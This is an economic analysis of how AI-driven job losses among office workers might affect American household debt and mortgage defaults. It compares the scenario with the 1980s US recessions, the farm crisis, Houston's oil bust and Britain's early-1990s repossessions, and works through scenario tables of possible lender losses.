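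Office workers who lose income will often have more savings, more home equity and better credit scores than factory workers did, so they can keep paying their debts for longer. The borrowers in exposed areas who took on the most debt in the 2000s also had good credit scores, and such a score would let a displaced office worker run up a large debt before a lender noticed anything wrong.

They are also more likely to live in places like Raleigh than in places like North Hickory. That should help, since areas with many graduates recovered from Chinese competition, but part of that recovery came from people moving away to find work. If AI reduces demand for the same office jobs in every city, moving will help less, and having many graduates could become a weakness.

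The largest difference may be the cost of credit. American house prices rose by 55 per cent after inflation between 2000 and 2007, and homeowners could borrow against the gain cheaply. Suppose an owner today owes $300,000 at 4 per cent and wants $20,000 to cover lost pay. Replacing the mortgage with a $320,000 loan at 6 per cent would raise the annual interest from $12,000 to $19,200. The extra $7,200 is equivalent to paying 36 per cent interest on the $20,000. A home-equity line at 9 per cent would cost $1,800 a year, but the owner might not qualify for one after losing pay.

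Households that can't afford to borrow to cover lost income have to cut their spending or miss payments sooner. Lenders would see the trouble earlier than they did in the 2000s, and each household would probably owe less at that point.

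## Downturns in which high interest rates met falling incomes

In the 1980s and early 1990s, American industrial workers, farmers, households in oil towns and British homeowners lost income during or soon after periods of very high interest rates, whereas the factory towns of the 2000s lost income when rates were low. Their outcomes differed widely. American foreclosures stayed rare even when unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s, while British homeowners lost a record number of homes in 1991, when fewer people were out of work than in 1985.

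### The American recessions of 1980–1982

The Federal Reserve tightened monetary policy in the autumn of 1979 to bring down inflation, and its policy rate reached about 19 per cent in 1981. Rates on new 30-year mortgages peaked at 17 to 18 per cent. Sales of existing homes fell by half within a few years. Unemployment rose from about 6 per cent in 1979 to 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982, with heavy losses in construction and manufacturing.

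Foreclosures also rose, but from a very low level. Lenders started foreclosure on 0.25 per cent of mortgages without government insurance in 1979 and 0.52 per cent in 1982, according to Elmer and Seelig's study for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, *The Rising Long-Term Trend of Single-Family Mortgage Foreclosure Rates* (1998). In 1997, when unemployment was half as high as in 1982, the share was 1.04 per cent. Many of these borrowers never lost their homes, because lenders start far more foreclosures than they complete.

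Most American mortgages had fixed rates, so the rise in interest rates hurt the lenders instead. Savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, had for decades funded these loans with deposits, and depositors now wanted more interest. A lender that earns 8 per cent on its old mortgages and pays depositors 12 per cent loses $4 a year on every $100 lent, even if every borrower pays on time. According to *The 1980's*, a chronology of American banking, 85 per cent of these associations were losing money in 1980.

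### Farmers with floating-rate debt

Many farmers had no such protection. American farm debt had quadrupled from $52 billion in 1970 to $207 billion in 1983, as lenders focused on the rising price of land and paid less attention to what it earned. One farmer quoted in the FDIC's *Banking and the Agricultural Problems of the 1980s* had a loan whose interest rate rose from 7 to 18.5 per cent. Another Iowan, just out of high school, bought 80 acres for $228,000 with a large bank loan. At the state's average corn revenue per acre in 1981, 80 acres brought in about $23,400 before costs. Interest on a loan for the full price would have been about $16,000 a year at 7 per cent and $42,000 at 18.5 per cent.

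High interest rates also reduced farmers' incomes by strengthening the dollar, which made American crops more expensive abroad. The dollar rose by 83 per cent against other currencies between 1980 and early 1985. Farm exports fell from $44 billion in 1981 to $26 billion in 1986, though economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to the dollar and how much to weak foreign economies. Adjusted for inflation, farm income dropped from $92 billion in the boom year of 1973 to $23 billion in 1980 and $8 billion in 1983.

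Land then lost value, partly because of the same interest rates. An acre that earns $100 a year after costs is worth $1,250 to a buyer who wants a return of 8 per cent, but only $833 to one who wants 12 per cent. The average price of American farmland fell 34 per cent between 1982 and 1987, and 62 per cent in Iowa. Farmers who couldn't make their payments could no longer clear their debts by selling a few fields.

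By late 1984, borrowers were behind on about 30 per cent of the $22 billion in loans from the Farmers Home Administration, a government lender for farmers whom other lenders had turned down. At banks that specialised in farm loans, the share of bad loans rose from 2.8 per cent at the end of 1982 to 6.7 per cent in mid-1986. One of these banks failed in 1981, and 62 failed in 1985. The FDIC history suggests that wealth built up during the boom absorbed the first few years of losses. The Farm Credit System, a national network of farmer-owned lenders, asked Congress for $6 billion in 1985 to avoid collapse.

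In the farm crisis, the same borrowers faced higher payments, lower income and falling collateral, as some households might in the worst version of an AI boom. But farmland both secures the loan and produces the income, so a fall in crop prices lowers the farmer's income and the value of the collateral together. A claims processor's house, by contrast, doesn't lose value just because an insurer buys software to do the job.

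### Oil towns with fixed-rate mortgages

The oil price fell from about $37 a barrel in April 1981 to $10 in August 1986. Texas lost about 250,000 jobs in 1986, and unemployment in Houston rose from 7.4 to 10.5 per cent between January and September of that year, while the national rate fell. The FDIC's *Banking Problems in the Southwest* traces Houston's housing crash partly to builders, who kept building houses at a record pace while employers laid off 160,000 people in 1982 and 1983. The typical resale price in Houston fell 23 per cent between 1983 and 1988, while the national price rose 27 per cent. At the end of 1985, forecasters expected more than 70,000 foreclosures in the city over the three years ending in 1986.

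Interest rates were already falling when the oil price crashed, but many homeowners had borrowed while rates were high. Suppose a Houston family bought an $80,000 house in 1983 with a $70,000 mortgage at a fixed 13.5 per cent, paying about $800 a month. By 1986, a new loan at 10 per cent would have cost about $190 a month less. But if the house had lost 23 per cent of its value, it would have been worth less than $62,000, and no lender would have refinanced the mortgage. The family would have had to keep paying the old rate.

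Mortgages like this produced some of the worst losses in the country. OFHEO, the federal office that then regulated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, examined 30-year fixed-rate loans across nearly 4,000 combinations of states and years for *Risk-Based Capital* (1996). The loans that performed worst were made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Measured by value, 14.9 per cent of them defaulted within ten years. Losses came to 9.4 per cent of all the money lent, compared with 2.1 per cent nationally on loans made between 1979 and 1985. In the Houston area, losses on loans made in 1982 and 1983 reached 11 per cent.

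Borrowers with smaller deposits defaulted far more often. In the worst-hit states, default rates ranged from 2.2 per cent for loans of up to 60 per cent of the home's value to 26.4 per cent for loans above 90 per cent. Some of that difference may be due to income, because people who can afford a large deposit tend to have more money in reserve.

The FDIC history, drawing on a newspaper report, describes many Houston owners as walking away from their homes. Many people left Texas to look for work, and a lender can't easily tell an owner who leaves because there are no jobs from one who could have kept paying. These may therefore not have been the strategic defaults that Ganong and Noel found to be rare.

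Between 1980 and 1989, 425 Texas banks also failed, as did nine of the state's ten largest bank holding companies. Most of their losses came from loans to oil companies and commercial property developers, so the failures provide little evidence of how much damage household defaults can do by themselves.

### Britain from 1989 to 1993

Almost all British mortgages had variable rates at the time, so borrowers felt rate increases quickly. The typical mortgage rate rose from 9.5 per cent in spring 1988 to 14.5 per cent at the end of 1989 (Boleat, 1994, *The 1985-1993 Housing Market in the United Kingdom*). On a £50,000 interest-only loan, that increase raises the monthly payment from £396 to £604 before tax relief.

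| Year | Average unemployment | Homes repossessed | Mortgages six months or more behind, at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2.43 million | 18,510 | 0.62% |
| 1989 | 1.84 million | 15,810 | 0.88% |
| 1990 | 1.65 million | 43,890 | 1.69% |
| 1991 | 2.24 million | 75,540 | 2.81% |
| 1992 | 2.75 million | 68,540 | 3.55% |

All the figures in the table are from Boleat. The number of borrowers at least six months behind on their mortgages rose by half during 1989, although average unemployment was well below its 1988 level. Higher payments are the most likely cause, and this is the clearest evidence from any of these downturns that higher payments can push borrowers into arrears even when jobs are plentiful. But fewer than 1 in 100 mortgages were that far behind at the end of 1989. The share quadrupled over the next three years as unemployment rose and house prices fell.

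*House prices, arrears and possessions*, published in May 1992 by the Bank of England economists Breedon and Joyce, examines why the recession of the early 1990s was so much worse for homeowners than earlier ones. As before, people fell behind on their mortgages mainly because of unemployment and relationship breakdown. In earlier recessions they could sell their home or borrow more against it, but many now owed more than their home was worth. More than half of first-time buyers in 1989 had borrowed at least 95 per cent of the price, and more than a third had borrowed all of it. By early 1993, house prices had fallen by about 30 per cent in London and the South East but by only 1 per cent in Scotland.

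Lower interest rates gave borrowers only limited help. In July 1991 a minister told Parliament that the government had cut rates by four points in nine months, saving the average borrower more than £60 a month (Hansard, 1991). Yet the share of mortgages at least six months behind rose from 2.3 per cent that summer to 3.55 per cent at the end of 1992. That saving does little for someone who has lost their salary. In Breedon and Joyce's model, a one-point cut prevents about 1,500 repossessions a year, so a four-point cut would prevent about 6,000, or about 8 per cent of the 1991 total. The true effect may be larger, because the model leaves out any jobs that lower rates create.

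Repossessions fell after 1991 even though more people were behind on their payments. Lenders let many borrowers pay less than they owed, and the state spent about £1 billion a year covering mortgage interest for people without an income. Some borrowers therefore stayed in their homes while their arrears grew. The number of borrowers at least a year behind peaked at 151,810 in 1993, according to the UK Housing Review's *Mortgage arrears and repossessions*.

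British lenders lost 1.8 per cent of their outstanding mortgage lending, about three times as much as in the global financial crisis. Including insurers' losses, the total was 2.8 per cent, according to the Bank of England's *How does household financial resilience compare to the early 1990s recession?* (2023). Several newer lenders stopped lending. Nine of the 117 building societies, which specialised in mortgages, merged into larger ones after making or predicting losses, but none became insolvent. Boleat partly attributes the economy's failure to recover in 1992 to homeowners with negative equity, who were less willing to spend. Because lenders lost money, house prices fell and spending was weak, Britain's experience counts as a moderate household debt crisis.

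### Why so few Americans lost their homes in 1980–1982

If fixed mortgage payments were the main reason for the low number of American foreclosures, British borrowers should have fared much worse in the same years, because their payments rose with interest rates.

| | House prices held up | House prices fell |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fixed payments | United States, 1982: lenders started foreclosure on 0.52% of mortgages | Houston area, loans from 1982–83: losses of 11% of the money lent |
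| Mostly variable payments | Britain, 1980: lenders repossessed 0.06% of mortgaged homes | Britain, 1991: lenders repossessed 0.77% of mortgaged homes |

The figures measure different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful. British mortgage rates were about 15 per cent in 1980 and unemployment was climbing fast, but lenders repossessed only 3,480 homes. Unemployment eventually caused more repossessions, even while house prices were rising. In 1985, when 3.3 million people were out of work, lenders repossessed 19,300 homes. They repossessed almost four times as many in 1991, although a million fewer people were unemployed.

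Fixed payments must have helped some American families, but they can't be the whole explanation. Years of high inflation had also raised borrowers' pay and the price of their homes in both countries, while their debts stayed the same.

Suppose an American family earning $1,000 a month after tax took out a $32,000 mortgage at 9 per cent in 1975. The monthly payment would be $257, or 26 per cent of its income. If its pay grew by 8 per cent a year, that share would fall to 17.5 per cent by 1980. A 20 per cent pay cut would then raise it to 22 per cent, still less than when the family bought the house. If pay grew by 3 per cent a year instead, about the American rate in November 2026, the same cut would leave the payment at 28 per cent of income.

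High inflation can also keep the cash price of houses from falling when their real value drops. British house prices fell by 45 per cent after inflation between 1973 and 1977, and by only about 20 per cent in the later slump. But inflation in the 1970s was so high that houses didn't get cheaper in pounds, and few owners ended up in negative equity. If house prices fall by 20 per cent after inflation over four years, and inflation is 15 per cent a year, the cash price still rises by 40 per cent. With inflation at 3.7 per cent a year, the rate that Federal Reserve officials expect for 2026, the cash price falls by 7 per cent, enough to wipe out a 5 per cent deposit.

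Most studies of American mortgages also find that home equity matters. In *Equity and Nonequity Determinants of FHA Single-Family Mortgage Foreclosures in the 1980s*, Hendershott and Schultz examined loans from 1975 to 1987 insured by the Federal Housing Administration, many of which went to buyers with small deposits. They found that equity was central to whether these loans ended in foreclosure, and that unemployment also played a part. In 1982, lenders started foreclosure on 1.06 per cent of such loans, twice the rate for mortgages without government insurance.

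Elmer and Seelig find that debt and savings explain foreclosures between 1951 and 1997 better than unemployment does. In their simplest calculation, each extra percentage point of unemployment is associated with a foreclosure rate 0.05 points higher. Once they account for how much households owe relative to what they own, the effect drops to 0.02 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They caution that the effects of measures that rise together over decades can be hard to separate. But Americans entered the 1980s with saving habits that better prepared them for losing a job. They had saved between 6.6 and 9.5 per cent of their income every year since 1950, compared with 3.8 per cent in 1997. In 2026 the saving rate was again close to its historical low.

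### Where an AI boom would differ

Farmers and oil workers lost income because farm and oil prices fell, which helped buyers. Even a laid-off driller in Houston paid less for petrol. In an AI boom, a claims processor could earn less while paying more for electricity, so the same pay cut would leave less money for the mortgage.

But house prices might hold up better than they did in Texas. Houston had far too many new houses and depended on one industry. American homebuilding has been weak during the AI boom, and insurance offices are spread across many cities. House prices would be at greater risk in a city that depends heavily on office work, or if AI replaced similar workers everywhere.

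The reasons for high interest rates also differ. In 1980 the Federal Reserve wanted to slow the economy to stop inflation, and accepted a recession to do it. Once inflation had fallen, it could cut rates, and many laid-off builders could return to work. If data-centre investment keeps the economy growing strongly, the central bank has no such reason to cut rates. But strong growth would also provide other jobs and more buyers for the couple's house, which borrowers in a deep recession lack.

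Interest rates were also much higher in the early 1980s, even after adjusting for inflation. In 1982 a new American mortgage cost about 16 per cent while prices rose by about 6 per cent, a real rate of roughly 10 per cent. The equivalent figure for late 2026 is about 2.8 per cent. Applying the British or farm default rates to 2026 therefore assumes a much larger shock to borrowing costs than has happened so far.

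### Job loss when credit is easy and when it is tight

When credit is easy, people who lose income can put off default. During the American recession of 2001, unemployment among homeowners rose from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent in a year, but new foreclosures barely increased. DSNews, a trade publication, attributes this largely to unusually high home equity. In the factory towns, homeowners borrowed to replace lost pay, and the extra foreclosures came only after house prices collapsed.

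When credit is tight, borrowers can't take out new loans to keep up their payments, so missed payments should appear sooner. This happened in Britain, where arrears started rising within about a year of the first rate increases. But farm banks didn't fail in large numbers until three years after land prices peaked. Borrowers with enough wealth can avoid default for a long time even when interest rates are high, and lenders with enough wealth can avoid failure.

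The British and farm crises also began with easy credit. For years, lenders had offered loans for the full price of a house or against increasingly expensive farmland, and borrowers got into trouble when rates rose and prices fell. American homeowners in 1980 had borrowed less relative to the value of their homes, and high interest rates alone pushed few of them into foreclosure.

The United States and Britain in the early 1980s show that high interest rates and mass unemployment don't always cause a wave of repossessions, and Houston shows that fixed payments don't always prevent large losses. The episodes can't show how much each cause contributed, because generous lending came before the fall in house prices or land values in all three severe cases, and foreclosures themselves push prices down. The severe cases are also well known because they were severe, and the federal housing regulator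 searched for the worst mortgages. None of the episodes combined strong national growth with lasting job losses among office workers, so a lender can't simply take a default rate from them and apply it to the claims processor.

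## What American households owe now and which borrowers AI threatens

The damage from a wave of job losses would depend on what borrowers owe, what they have saved and how much of their homes they own. American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, about $5 trillion more than in late 2019. Consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over those years, so inflation accounts for most of the increase. In the past year, debt grew by 2.8 per cent, slightly less than average hourly pay.

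The 2026 balances in the table come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026), and the earlier balances come from the same quarterly series. Debt in that series reached its pre-crisis peak in the third quarter of 2008.

| Type of debt ($ trillion) | Third quarter of 2008 | End of 2019 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 9.29 | 9.56 | 13.37 |
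| Home-equity lines | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Car loans | 0.81 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Student loans | 0.61 | 1.51 | 1.66 |
| Credit cards | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| Other | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| **Total** | **12.68** | **14.15** | **19.1** |

Mortgages make up 70 per cent of household debt, and they grew by $257 billion in the latest quarter. About half of that increase came from existing loans that had dropped off credit reports when a different company took over collecting the payments, and have now reappeared.

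### Borrowing against homes

Home-equity borrowing reached $459 billion in the second quarter, according to the New York Fed, after 17 quarterly increases in a row. That was $142 billion above its low in early 2022. It rose by $23 billion in the third quarter, the largest increase since 2005. International Business Times' *Americans Tap Home Equity At Fastest Pace In 21 Years* (2026) links the growth to high mortgage rates, which discourage owners from refinancing or moving. A home-equity line lets them borrow without giving up a low-rate mortgage.

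Balances are still about 30 per cent lower than in 2008, before adjusting for inflation. Credit records also don't show whether owners are borrowing to build a kitchen or to replace lost pay, as many homeowners did in factory towns in the 2000s.

Most owners have a good deal of equity to borrow against. Homeowners as a group own about 70 per cent of the value of their homes, compared with less than half during the worst of the housing slump after 2008. But about two in five owners have no mortgage, and they raise the average. If 100 families each have a $400,000 house, 40 of them have no mortgage, and the group owns 70 per cent of the total value, then the other 60 owe an average of $200,000 each, half the value of their homes. Recent buyers with small deposits own much less. *US household finances under pressure as debt, home prices diverge* (Randall, 2026) described a housing market that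 was cooling in November.

### How much of their income goes on debt

American households spent a little over 11 per cent of their disposable income on required debt payments in 2025, about the same share as in 2019 and well below the 2007 peak of nearly 16 per cent. The share has stayed moderate partly because many homeowners still have mortgages from years when rates were low.

Crowell (2026), in *Workers Lose 52 Cents of Every Dollar Gained to Pay Down Debt*, gives a much more alarming account, citing research that debt payments are rising eight times as fast as take-home pay. Suppose a worker takes home $5,000 a month and pays $325 of it towards debts. If pay rises by 1 per cent and payments by 8 per cent, the worker earns $50 more and puts $26 of it, or 52 cents of each extra dollar, towards debt. But the share of pay going to debt rises only from 6.5 to 7 per cent. The worker has good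 reason to feel that the raise disappeared, but a change of that size would cause few defaults unless it continued for years.

### Which loans go unpaid

About 5 per cent of household debt was delinquent at the end of September, up from 4.7 per cent three months earlier. The share reached almost 12 per cent in early 2010, when mortgages made up most of the delinquent debt. Student loans and credit cards now account for a large part of it.

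In the second quarter, 3.3 per cent of household debt was at least 90 days late, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Serious Delinquencies Edge Lower While Mortgage Transitions Rise* (2026). That is about $620 billion, of which about $175 billion was student loans. Roughly $160 billion was credit card debt, if the share of card debt that was late stayed near its March level. So the two together made up more than half of this late debt, though they were less than a sixth of all household debt.

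For cards, cars and mortgages, the most useful comparison over time is the share of balances that became seriously delinquent within a year:

| Type of debt | Before the pandemic | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 5.2% | 6.9% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Car loans | 2.4% | 3.0% (end of 2025) |
| Mortgages | Slightly below 1.4% | About 1.4% (end of 2025) |

The card figures come from Bragg's *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (2026), the car figures from the New York Fed's *CDIAC Regional Economic Presentation* (2026), and the mortgage figures from the National Association of Home Builders (2026). The association compares the card delinquency rate of 7.1 per cent at the end of 2025 with the rate early in the recession that began in late 2007. By contrast, the mortgage delinquency rate remained low by historical standards in the third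 quarter of 2026, although more mortgages became seriously delinquent.

A second measure makes card debt look much worse. The share of card balances at least 90 days late rose from 7.6 per cent in late 2022 to 12.8 per cent in early 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Distressed Are Consumers?* (2026). This measure counts all bad debt on credit reports, however old, so it can keep rising after new delinquencies level off. If 7 per cent of balances go bad each year and stay on the reports for 13 months, about 7.6 per cent will be late at any time. If they stay for 22 months, the share is 12.8 per cent, although borrowers are no more likely to fall behind. The share of balances that goes bad each year is therefore a better guide to whether households' trouble is growing, and for cards it has edged down.

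Student loans are harder to judge. The share at least 90 days late rose from 10.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 10.9 per cent in the third, close to its level before the pandemic. But in March about 7 million borrowers were in forbearance under a government repayment plan called SAVE and did not have to make payments. Some of them will probably fall behind once they have to pay again.

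Lenders have been far more careful with mortgages than they were before 2008. McBride (2026), in *Q3 NY Fed Report*, points out that almost all recent borrowers have credit scores above 620 and a large majority score above 760. In the bubble years of 2003 to 2006, lenders made many more loans to people with low scores. Foreclosures rose in the third quarter of 2026 but stayed below their pre-pandemic level, and no state stands out the way Nevada, Arizona, Florida and California did in the housing bust.

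### The gap between poor and rich neighbourhoods

Credit card delinquency varies widely by income, which national averages don't show. *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, uses anonymous credit reports to sort borrowers into four groups by the average income in their ZIP code. In the poorest group, 10.3 per cent of card balances became seriously delinquent over the past year, compared with 4.4 per cent in the richest. Both rates were above their pre-pandemic levels, and the gap has widened since 2022. Because the groups are based on neighbourhood averages, the gap between poor and rich individuals could be even larger.

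They also grouped cards by issue date: before 2017, 2017–19, 2020–22 and since early 2023. According to EconoTimes' *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending* (2026), the poorest neighbourhoods' share of new credit limits rose by nearly two percentage points early in the pandemic. The median credit score of people receiving new cards fell from 699 in 2017–19 to 688 in 2020–22. Borrowers' credit quality probably fell by more than this, because pandemic relief kept some of them from being recorded as late, which raised their scores. Cards issued in 2020–22 accounted for many of the new serious delinquencies in 2023 and early 2024.

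Looser lending is part of the explanation, but the researchers think the economy mattered more, including the end of pandemic support and the rise in prices and borrowing costs. They expect new card delinquencies to keep falling as the pandemic cards become a smaller share of the total, provided there is no economic shock. Large job losses from AI would be such a shock.

The recent improvement may not mean that households are healthier. The Philadelphia Fed's *Is Household Financial Health Improving* adjusts for changes in who borrows and finds that the risk of delinquency is still rising further above its pre-pandemic level, especially for people with low and moderate incomes. Stricter lending can hide such a rise. Suppose that of 1,000 borrowers, 700 have a 3 per cent risk of falling behind and 300 have a 15 per cent risk, so 66 fall behind. Lenders then become stricter, and the mix shifts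 to 800 safer borrowers and 200 riskier ones. Even if the risks rise to 3.5 and 17 per cent, only 62 fall behind.

Mortgages show a similar divide. In the poorest ZIP codes, the share of mortgage debt at least 90 days late rose from 0.5 per cent in 2021 to 3.0 per cent at the end of 2025, while delinquency rates in the richest stayed low, according to MNI's *Lower Income US Borrowers See Rise In Delinquencies*. The increase looks especially steep because relief programmes kept the 2021 figure unusually low. Delinquencies have risen fastest where house prices are falling or the job market is weakening, as the double-trigger theory of default predicts.

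### Which exposed workers have debts

Economists usually measure an occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. Office jobs score high, while building, cleaning and care work score low. Exposure tends to rise with pay, but clerks and call-centre workers on modest wages are also highly exposed. A high score means only that AI could change the job, which may raise some workers' pay.

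Credit records don't list occupation or income, so estimating what workers exposed to AI owe requires combining several kinds of evidence. Savings differ greatly by age and income. In the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of family wealth, the typical household headed by someone under 35 had about $5,400 in bank and similar accounts, while the typical household in the top tenth of incomes had more than $100,000. Roughly four in ten of the younger households owned a home.

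The two hypothetical households below show how differently a job loss could affect lenders. The first is a couple in which a senior analyst earns most of the income, and the second is a 24-year-old customer-service worker who rents. Neither receives unemployment benefits.

| | Analyst's household | Young worker |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly take-home pay before the job loss | $14,000 | $3,000 |
| Monthly take-home pay after it | $6,000 | $0 |
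| Rent and other necessities | $6,000 | $1,950 |
| Required debt payments | $4,500 | $750 |
| Monthly shortfall | $4,500 | $2,700 |
| Savings | $45,000 | $2,700 |
| Time until the savings run out | 10 months | 1 month |
| Total debt | $630,000 | $45,000 |

The young worker misses payments on a student loan, a car loan and a credit card almost at once. The analyst's household can keep paying for most of a year, and could then sell the house if it has enough equity. But the household owes as much as 14 young workers. Job losses among junior staff would therefore quickly raise the number of late borrowers, while job losses among senior staff would put far more money at risk.

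They would also take longer to show up in the data. If the analyst's household stops paying when its savings run out, its mortgage becomes seriously delinquent about 13 months after the layoff. The low rate of mortgage delinquency in September 2026 is therefore little evidence of what will happen to well-paid people who lost their jobs that summer.

Some of these people have less of a financial cushion than their wealth suggests. Household net worth rose by $6.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, mostly because share prices rose, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026). A software engineer whose savings are in technology shares could lose a job and much of those savings in the same slump.

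The risk also depends on where exposed workers live. Much of the best-paid office work is in large, expensive cities, where people need big mortgages. If several employers in one city cut the same kinds of jobs, homeowners there may struggle to find buyers. A lender with customers across the country would be safer than one that lends mainly in that city.

### Whether AI already affects repayment

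The clearest job losses so far are among people in their early twenties in occupations exposed to AI. Borrowers under 30 also had the highest rate of new serious delinquency on credit cards, but that could be true even without AI, because young borrowers often have new cards, and new cards have historically been the most likely to go unpaid.

The neighbourhood data are also evidence against AI as a main cause of the recent rise in missed payments. Credit card delinquency rose most sharply between 2022 and 2024, before the recent advances in AI, and most steeply in poorer areas. If layoffs of well-paid office workers were driving the rise, it should have been steeper in richer neighbourhoods. AI might still be hurting clerks and junior staff who live in poorer areas, which ZIP code averages wouldn't show.

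Hurlin and Pérignon assumed the loss of income in their stress test, so it can't settle the question. A better test would link payroll records to credit reports, then compare borrowers of the same age, pay and credit score in jobs with different exposure to AI. If the more exposed borrowers began missing more payments after their employers adopted AI, that would be good evidence of an effect.

### How much mortgage debt could fall behind

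A simple calculation gives a sense of scale:

Extra late mortgage debt = total mortgage debt × share owed by exposed households × share of those households that lose a job × chance that a job loss leads to missed payments

Total mortgage debt is $13.4 trillion. The other numbers are assumptions:

- **Exposed households owe 40 per cent of mortgage debt.** This is a guess, chosen to be fairly high because many exposed workers earn enough to have large mortgages.
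- **Between 10 and 50 per cent of them lose a job.** The range runs from a bad recession for office workers to a collapse in demand for them.
- **Between 5 and 20 per cent of those fall behind because of it.** The low figure is Gerardi and colleagues' estimate of how much unemployment raises the chance of default. The high one is close to the default rate they found among households with very little income to spare and little or no home equity. The middle figure of 10 per cent is near the rate among all households with very little income to spare.

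The table shows the extra late debt as a share of all mortgage debt, with the amount in brackets.

| Exposed households that lose a job | 5% fall behind | 10% fall behind | 20% fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% ($27 billion) | 0.4% ($54 billion) | 0.8% ($107 billion) |
| 20% | 0.4% ($54 billion) | 0.8% ($107 billion) | 1.6% ($214 billion) |
| 50% | 1.0% ($134 billion) | 2.0% ($268 billion) | 4.0% ($536 billion) |

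About 9 per cent of mortgage debt was seriously delinquent at the peak in early 2010, compared with roughly 1 per cent now. Even the worst case in the table would raise the current share only to about 5 per cent, and it would require an extraordinary number of layoffs. If exposed jobs make up 40 per cent of employment and no one laid off finds new work, losing a tenth of those jobs would raise the unemployment rate from 4 to about 8 per cent, and losing half would raise it to about 23 per cent.

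The same method would have badly underestimated the rise in delinquency during the last crisis, so these results are less reassuring than they look. Unemployment rose by about five percentage points between 2007 and late 2009. If 20 per cent of those extra unemployed borrowers had fallen behind, serious delinquency would have risen by one percentage point, but it rose by about eight.

The calculation leaves out several things that made the last crisis so bad. House prices fell, so people in trouble couldn't sell. Many borrowers had taken out risky loans. Far more people lost a job at some point than were unemployed at any one time, and late loans accumulated while foreclosures proceeded slowly. The table is therefore a guide to what job losses might do if house prices hold steady and most mortgages are sound. McBride's figures suggest most mortgages are sound, but nobody knows what would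 happen to house prices if office workers across the country lost income at the same time.

Negative equity alone doesn't close the gap. Ganong and Noel estimate that it makes the default rate 43 per cent higher, which would raise an increase of 0.8 percentage points to about 1.1, though their estimate leaves out the wider effects of a housing slump.

The table has errors in both directions even if house prices don't fall. It somewhat overstates the increase because Gerardi and colleagues counted two missed payments as a default, while the 2010 figure counts only loans at least 90 days late. Exposed professionals also have more savings than the average borrower in that research. But workers whose occupation is disappearing may stay out of work longer, and the table omits people who keep their jobs but take a large pay cut.

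A single city could fare much worse than the country. If exposed households owe 60 per cent of a city's mortgage debt, 30 per cent of them lose a job, and 20 per cent of those then fall behind on payments, the share of the city's mortgage debt that is late rises by 3.6 percentage points. One such city would hardly change the national figure, though twenty would be a serious problem for their lenders.

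Lenders would lose much less than the total late debt, because many borrowers catch up or sell their homes. Suppose half of the late debt ends in foreclosure and lenders lose 30 per cent of what those borrowers owe. In the middle case, with $107 billion of late debt, lenders would lose about $16 billion, or 0.1 per cent of all mortgage debt. In the worst case, they would lose about $80 billion, or 0.6 per cent, a third of the share that British lenders lost in the early 1990s.

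## Whether defaults would spread into a wider crisis

Mortgage losses of $16 billion in the middle case of job loss, or $80 billion in the worst, would not by themselves bring down American lenders. A crisis would require defaults to cause further losses. Households in trouble spend less, so other people lose their jobs. Foreclosed homes sell cheaply and lower the prices of homes nearby, and lenders that have lost money turn away customers who could have repaid. All of this happened between 2007 and 2010, so economists can estimate how strong each effect was.

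### When indebted households spend less

House prices fell much further in some parts of the United States than in others after 2006. *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) used those differences to measure how losing housing wealth affected spending. Households cut their spending by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lost. The cut per dollar was about three times as large in areas where owners typically owed 90 per cent of their home's value as in areas where they owed 30 per cent.

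The effect may be smaller. Using data back to the 1980s, Guren, McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate it at about 3 cents per dollar of housing wealth. American homes are now worth roughly $46 trillion, judging by how much owners owe and their equity as a share of home values. A 10 per cent fall in prices would reduce yearly spending by about $140 billion on the lower estimate and by $230 billion to $320 billion on the higher one, or between 0.4 and 1 per cent of GDP.

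Lower spending then leads to job losses. In *What Explains the 2007–2009 Drop in Employment?* (2014), Mian and Sufi separated jobs that depend on local customers, such as shop and restaurant jobs, from jobs making goods for the whole country. Counties where housing wealth fell most lost many more of the local jobs, while factory jobs fell at about the same rate everywhere. If businesses had cut jobs mainly because they were uncertain about the future, factories in the worst-hit counties should have cut more jobs too. An early version of the paper attributed almost 4 million lost jobs, or 65 per cent of the total, to weaker household spending. That figure depends on assumptions about how people divide their spending between local and national goods, so it is much less certain than the difference between counties.

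These further job losses eventually stop. If every 100 layoffs cause 30 more, and those 30 cause nine, the total settles at about 143. It would grow without limit only if each lost job led to the loss of at least one other. Even in the factory towns with few graduates, every 100 jobs lost to Chinese imports led to the loss of only about 50 more.

### Foreclosures and the houses nearby

Lenders usually sell foreclosed homes quickly and cheaply. Campbell, Giglio and Pathak (2011), in *Forced Sales and House Prices*, studied two decades of Massachusetts home sales and found that foreclosed homes sold for 27 per cent less than similar ones, partly because many were in poor condition. Each foreclosure also lowered the price of a house about 80 metres away by around 1 per cent. If 20 houses worth $400,000 each are that close, their owners lose a total of $80,000, about three-quarters of the $108,000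 discount on a foreclosed house that would otherwise sell for $400,000.

Gerardi, Rosenblatt and colleagues found in *Foreclosure Externalities* (2015) that homes whose owners were behind on the mortgage lowered nearby prices even before the lender took them, probably because the owners had stopped maintaining their homes. They considered the effect very small for any one house.

Large numbers of foreclosures can do additional harm by putting many homes up for sale at once. Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2015) compared states where lenders need a court's permission to foreclose with states where they don't. Lenders in states without this requirement were twice as likely to foreclose on a borrower who was behind, and house prices, homebuilding and car sales fell further there between 2007 and 2009. There is some evidence that those states later recovered faster.

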